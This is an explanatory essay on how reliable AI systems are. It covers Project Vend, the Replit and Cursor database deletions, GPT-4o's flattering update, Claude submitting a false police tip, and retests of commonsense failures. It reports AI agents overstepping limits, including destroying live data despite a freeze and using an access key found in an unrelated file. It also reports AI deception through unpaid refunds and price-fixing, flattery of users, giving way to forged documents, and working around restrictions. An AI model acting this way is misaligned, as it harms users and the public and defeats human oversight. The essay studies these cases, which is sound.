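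### Code changes at Google DeepMind

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google DeepMind published the 88% figure, which covers ordinary work rather than a test.

This figure combines cases in which the programmer had to rescue the work with cases in which the programmer told the model which of two reasonable designs to use. The model hasn't done anything wrong in the second kind of case, so the figure shouldn't be read as a failure rate of 88%. It does show that writing most of the code is very different from doing most of the job unaided. To measure brittleness, a company would have to record why each person stepped in.

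### Project Vend

Individual cases often show how a failure developed and what the company did about it, though they don't show how common such failures are. For about a month in early 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office, in partnership with Andon Labs, which tests AI systems. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system, while people did the physical work.

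Someone offered the model $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, the model agreed and announced that it would end discounts, but it was offering them again within days. The shop started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

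Anthropic's explanation was that the model's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests, and that it lacked proper business tools. For the second phase, described in December 2025, the company used newer models, gave them records of costs and customers, and added a second AI agent as a manager. Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to procedures, such as requiring the model to look up prices and delivery times before making an offer. The manager helped less, because it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused.

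The weakness under social pressure returned when customers tried harder. Anthropic and Andon Labs installed a similar shop at *The Wall Street Journal*, where reporters talked the model into giving away nearly all its stock. After the developers added a manager agent there too, a reporter produced forged board documents, and both agents accepted them. The shop finished more than $1,000 in debt. A model that handles money on the open internet would face customers this determined, though few real shops do.

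A later simulation suggests that pliability isn't a permanent trait of language models. In February 2026 Andon Labs told Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximize the balance of a simulated vending business. The model made a record profit, partly by promising refunds it never paid and by fixing prices with competitors. Because the instruction encouraged ruthlessness, the result doesn't show how the model would run an ordinary shop. It does show that a model can become less pliable without getting better at judging what people would find acceptable.

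### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze, meaning that the agent was to change nothing without his permission. The agent still ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then wrote that the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it.

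After the deletion, the agent wrote that it had "panicked". This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible account of a mistake without access to what led to it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the deletion should never have been possible. The freeze existed only as text in the agent's context window, and nothing in the software prevented the agent from changing the live database.

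Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, making data easier to restore and adding a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without carrying them out. These changes limit the damage the agent can do by disobeying instructions, but don't make it more likely to follow them.

In April 2026 the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, reported that a coding agent from Cursor had deleted his live database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model than those of mid-2025, and used an access key it had found in an unrelated file. Better models may make such errors rarer, but a single error can still do serious damage if the agent has the necessary access.

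### OpenAI's flattering update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT more flattering. Users posted examples in which it praised absurd business ideas and congratulated someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The new version had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released it. Later experiments confirmed that users' approval is a poor safeguard against flattery.

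OpenAI restored the earlier version, added tests for flattery and said that problems with a model's behavior could now block a release. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that flattering replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on a test that it had designed itself to provoke them.

Developers can evidently reduce flattery through training, but they still have an incentive not to, because they may lose customers. Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold and asked for GPT-4o back. OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying customers within days and did not remove it from ChatGPT until February 2026.

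### Unintended actions on real websites

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during the company's own tests and internal work. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Submitting the form would be harmless on a simulated website, but a live one sends the tip to real investigators. The police marked the tip as spam and called the two-month delay before Anthropic detected and reported it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

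Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This should prevent a repeat during those tests. It doesn't change how the models judge a situation, so a lack of further incidents there would not be evidence that the models had improved. Customers, meanwhile, use agents mostly because they can act on real websites. The delay is also a reason for caution about counts of incidents, because even a developer testing its own model took months to notice what it had done.

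### Useful work in the same period

People's enthusiasm is unreliable evidence that a model is useful. In early 2025 the research group METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. When METR tried to repeat the study with newer tools, many programmers were unwilling to do tasks without AI. In February 2026 METR concluded that programmers were probably faster with AI by then, but that it could no longer determine by how much from its data.

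Stronger evidence comes from Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi. In 2025 Robert Korom and colleagues reported on 39,849 visits to 15 of its clinics. Some of the clinicians had a tool based on GPT-4o that checked their notes during each visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Physicians who later reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients' own reports of their recovery did not differ significantly between the two groups.

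GPT-4o also received the flattering update and gave many of the faulty news answers. At Penda, a clinician who knew the patient could ignore a bad warning, so the model's mistakes usually wasted only a little time. MYCIN's designers had planned for the same division of labor, but Penda's tool read notes that clinicians were already writing, so nobody had to enter cases separately.

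## Retests over time and the views of researchers

Critics who called a failure of AI fundamental usually gave examples, and anyone can try those examples on a newer system to check whether the failure persists. But developers can correct the answer to one example without fixing the cause of the failure, so a retest has to include new versions of the question as well as the original.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

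In 1972 the computer scientist Terry Winograd gave an example of a sentence that seems to require common sense to understand: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" means the councilmen, but it would mean the demonstrators if "feared" were changed to "advocated". The grammar is the same in both versions, so readers apparently rely on what they know about councils and demonstrations.

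In 2010 Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), three of whom had helped to create or promote the test, recount its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Levesque's best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The program has to say what is too large. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase.

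Each program saw only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A simple trick, such as always choosing the nearest noun, gives the same answer for both sentences, so it is right half the time. People score around 95%. The rules also excluded sentences that a program could solve by word association, such as one about a racecar passing a school bus "because it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. Good pairs were hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour, and researchers usually reported results on just 273 sentences.

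Six programs entered the only contest, held in 2016, and the best solved 58% of 60 pronoun problems. Most of the others used hand-written knowledge. Their builders had included only the facts needed for the published examples, and the programs did no better than chance on new problems.

Language models then beat the test within three years. One reached 72.5% on the 273 sentences in May 2019. Another reached 90.1% that November, after further training on WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 similar problems. The second model scored 79% on new WinoGrande problems, compared with 94% for people.

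Flaws in the test explain part of this success. Thirty-seven of the 273 sentences could be solved by association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, which people say of roofs much more often than of trees. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues also blamed lenient scoring and the leakage of answers from training text, and scores dropped significantly when they corrected for these problems. Scoring single sentences is more lenient than scoring pairs. A program that always chooses the nearest noun gets 50% of single sentences right but never both sentences of a pair, and a model that is right on 90% of sentences may be right on as few as 80% of pairs.

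Kocijan and colleagues concluded that beating the challenge did not show common sense. They had assumed that because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, a program would have to do so too. They also thought the test covered too little of everyday life and that, to make it easy to mark, they had not asked programs to explain their answers. In 2011 Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis that the challenge would attract clever brute-force methods that solved it without any understanding. Ed Hovy said the same year that a smart graduate student could probably solve it. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that reached 72.5%.

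People who thought pronouns would be a lasting obstacle for language models were wrong. But the test can't show whether the models of 2019 had common sense, and by then it was already too easy to reveal anything about later models.

### Marcus and Davis's questions for GPT-3

Gary Marcus and Davis ran 157 tests on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, for *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020). Most were openings of everyday stories that the model had to continue. In one, someone with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell anything wrong and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 proposed sawing the door in half. *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) presented such answers as proof that the model had a poor grasp of reality.

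Two years later the blogger Scott Alexander tried six of the failed prompts on an improved GPT-3. It got four right and one wrong, and gave one questionable answer. Davis and Marcus then reran almost the whole list for *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022). The success rate had risen only from 45% to 50%, but bizarre answers had become much rarer. The model now turned the table sideways, and predicted only that the juice wouldn't taste great. It also made new mistakes. When asked how many frogs are on a log if six sit on it, two leave and three join, GPT-3 had correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

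Davis and Marcus objected that Alexander had tested only failures, so he could find improvement but not deterioration. This bias is serious because a model that randomly answers each question correctly half the time will appear to have fixed half of its failures on a second try, without having improved. Their own list was biased in a different way, because they had written the questions to be difficult and discarded those that a game based on GPT-3 answered sensibly. The 45% figure therefore does not estimate how often the model succeeded in ordinary use.

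In 2023, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 had answered 15 of Marcus's published prompts correctly, including those about the juice and the table. Some readers suspected that OpenAI had trained the model on these prompts. One reader reworded a couple of them and found that GPT-4 did just as well. Another pointed out that the web pages discussing the examples mostly contained GPT-3's wrong answers, so training on those pages wouldn't obviously help. Neither point rules out that OpenAI deliberately trained GPT-4 on similar questions.

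*Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, had already raised similar suspicions. It described a question about a meaningless correlation with Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-3 at first produced nonsense about krill prices and North Korean cell phones, but later replied every time that there was no known reason for the correlation. These identical answers are weak evidence of a hand-made fix, because Davis and Marcus found that the 2022 version also varied much less on their own questions.

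### Newer failures

In 2023, Davis and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson also wrote 105 original science problems and tested them on GPT-4 with mathematical tools. When Davis repeated the test on o1-preview in September 2024, the model did much better but often failed on problems that required spatial reasoning. In their late 2024 essay *AI still lacks "common" sense, 70 years later*, Davis and Marcus list some of o1-preview's mistakes, such as treating an astronaut on the far side of the moon as able to see the earth and confusing a pendulum's upswing with its downswing.

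Models have since become very good at formal physics. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts checked six physics tests and found faulty answer keys, ambiguous questions or marking errors in all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol solved over 90% of the problems in each corrected set at least once in four tries. Some of the failures that critics counted against models were therefore due to faulty tests. But solving these well-defined problems doesn't guarantee that a model can work out what an astronaut sees. In November 2026, positions, directions and paths still caused many of the errors on Humanity's First Exam, though mostly in questions with pictures.

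The late-2024 essay by Davis and Marcus also cites a test in which AI agents attempted 175 office tasks, and the best agent completed 24%. One agent couldn't find the colleague it was supposed to contact, so it changed another user's name to that colleague's. Agents have become far more capable since, but Anthropic's disclosures of October 2026 show that a current model may still work around an obstacle when it should stop.

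People began retesting the car wash question when it was only a few months old. In May 2026 the blogger chorrocks, in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, reported trying it on the GPT models available in ChatGPT. Every model failed with reasoning switched off, and all except GPT-5.4 passed with it switched on. Four supposedly different models gave the same wrong answer word for word, so chorrocks counted them as one failure. In a later poll of about 50 models, Opper's *I want to wash my car*, 36 of 49 votes (73%) were for walking, compared with 79% in the first test, but the two groups of models differed. In July GPT-5.4 also failed about half of Li and colleagues' trials with the similar question about new tires.

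The table shows how far each failure has gone away. It includes the Alice problem from 2024.

| Failure and date | Later result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns in Winograd's pairs, 2016 | About 90% right in 2019 | Fixed on the published test |
| Grape juice treated as poison, 2020 | GPT-4 right in 2023 | Fixed, apparently in new wordings too |
| Table too wide for a doorway, 2020 | Right in 2022 and 2023 | Fixed |
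| Number of sisters Alice's brother has, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet right on the original, wrong on a new version | Fixed only in its published wording, for that model |
| View from the far side of the moon, 2024 | Related spatial errors in 2026 | Type of error persists |
| Walking to the car wash, February 2026 | Most GPT models right in May, but only with reasoning | Persists in some models and settings |

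### A patch for each example

Davis and Marcus conclude that any single failure can be fixed, but that new ones "keep rolling in because no robust solution has been found". On this view, language model developers are in the same position as the engineers who patched expert systems case by case. If Davis and Marcus are right, models will do well on published failures, and people will keep finding equally simple new ones with little effort.

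The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell supports much of this in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. A person's skill at one task is usually a good guide to their related skills, but a language model may solve one problem and fail on a similar one. Mitchell argues that ordinary tests hide this unevenness. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended and much worse on later ones, which suggests that it had seen the earlier ones. A model can also be right for the wrong reason. In 2018 researchers found that a network trained to recognize skin cancer was more likely to call a growth malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because doctors had often measured the malignant growths.

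Most of Mitchell's evidence comes from older models, and contamination can't explain proofs of previously unproved conjectures. But her advice about testing doesn't depend on that evidence. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she recommends borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, since they can't assume that a correct response has the same cause as it would in an adult.

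The Yale Review also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who did much to make models larger. He said in late 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this fundamental. In the same interview, he compared a model to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and excels at it, but is less promising in a wider career than a gifted student who practiced for 100 hours. He thought researchers could remove this failure by finding better ways for systems to learn.

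### Failures that shrink with progress

Alexander disagreed, arguing in his 2022 essay *My Bet* that larger models will stop making such mistakes. He had already predicted that image generators would soon stop mixing up the parts of a complicated request. A reader called Vitor replied that this would take an internal model of the world, which the systems lacked. They agreed that Alexander would win a bet if, by June 2025, a program could get at least three of five set requests right within ten tries each. One request was for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in its mouth. Alexander claimed victory within months but withdrew the claim when readers objected to the pictures. By 2025, an image generator in ChatGPT met the conditions.

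The bet is better evidence than most retests because the two men fixed the prompts and the rules in advance. However, it still used published prompts. It shows that a particular weakness went away, but the reason is unclear because OpenAI had changed both the design and the size of its image generator in the meantime.

Alexander writes in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that Marcus offered a bet of his own, that he and Davis would find many failures of reasoning within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he expected the same. Marcus, in turn, accepted in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that models kept getting better. The two therefore agreed that old errors would disappear and new ones would turn up, but they disagreed about whether the remaining errors had a common cause that scaling couldn't remove.

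If the failures are shrinking, newer models should do better on simple questions they have never seen, and critics should find it harder to come up with new failures. Results on SimpleBench support the first prediction. It has over 200 everyday questions and trick questions, most of them unpublished, and was designed so that people with a high school education would beat the best models. In late 2024 the top model, o1-preview, scored 41.7%, while nine people averaged 83.7%. Claude Fable later scored 81.9%, and the project has since crossed out the statement on its website that people outperform every model tested. Nine people are too few for an exact comparison with models, but Claude Fable scored about twice as high as o1-preview on the same kind of question.

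The evidence on the second prediction is mixed. In 2020, Marcus and Davis could write questions by hand that GPT-3 failed about half the time. In 2026, Wu and colleagues needed software to make their questions hard enough, though the best model still went ahead without objecting on 31% of them. But the car wash question came from an ordinary social network user.

Some confident claims about what models could never do have held up poorly. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, part of a 2022 debate with Aaronson, Steven Pinker argued that extending a text is different from expressing and understanding intentions, and that this was why nobody used GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs. The distinction may be sound, but people now use language models for both tasks.

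### Unreliability that tests don't measure

Kelly and colleagues explain the remaining failures differently. They argue that developers usually measure the hardest thing a model can do and seldom check whether it does easy things every time. A model may therefore have an ability without using it consistently. If they are right, models will solve nearly every simple task on some attempts but fall short when they have to succeed on every attempt and every close variant.

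Their exam supports this. The gap between the two measures ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent of 18 models to 80.1 for the least. But some gap was inevitable because they chose questions on which models had made mistakes. Testing later models on the same exam could show whether consistency improves as fast as ability.

Unreliability also doesn't explain all of the failures. GPT-4 did better on some versions of the Alice problem than on others, which wouldn't have happened if it had failed at random. The chatbots in chorrocks's test weren't failing at random either, since switching on reasoning corrected nearly all of them.

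These explanations are partly compatible. New failures can keep appearing while their overall rate falls, and the remaining ones can be cases where a model has the ability but doesn't use it. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to write simple questions without first checking which ones current models fail, keep them secret, and test every new generation of models on the same set, with several variants of each question and several attempts at each. The error rate should fall steadily across all variants if the failures are shrinking, but hardly change if developers are only patching examples.

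### What researchers expected

In May and June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced language models. They based their main results on 327 people who had published at least two papers each at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of those eligible. Only 17% agreed that existing techniques, scaled up with the data and computing power available this century, would solve practically any important problem in the field. Respondents had guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree.

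In the same survey, 51% of respondents agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some nontrivial sense, and 49% did not. Nothing since then can settle the question, because people who disagree about what understanding is can look at the same proof or the same blunder and keep their opinions.

In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. Of the respondents, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas. About 60% doubted that researchers would soon solve the problem of factual accuracy.

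These answers are partly out of date. Probably few of the respondents expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026. But the proof doesn't show that the 76% were wrong, because the question was about general intelligence, and models that prove theorems still fail some elementary questions. Much of the recent progress came from training with rewards for correct answers, and it is unclear whether respondents counted that as a "current approach".

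The doubts about accuracy have held up better. The best models make far fewer factual errors than those of early 2025, but they still make some. Whether the problem counts as solved depends on how many errors a user can tolerate.

Answers also depend heavily on the wording. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. When the question was instead about machines being able to take over every *occupation*, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, so neither date deserves much confidence.

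Surveys like these can show that experts disagree about a claim, even one thought to be settled. A forecast with a date and a clear test can also be checked, as Alexander's was. But a majority can't establish that a failure is structural, because that depends partly on methods nobody has invented yet, and most respondents know the methods of their own time best.
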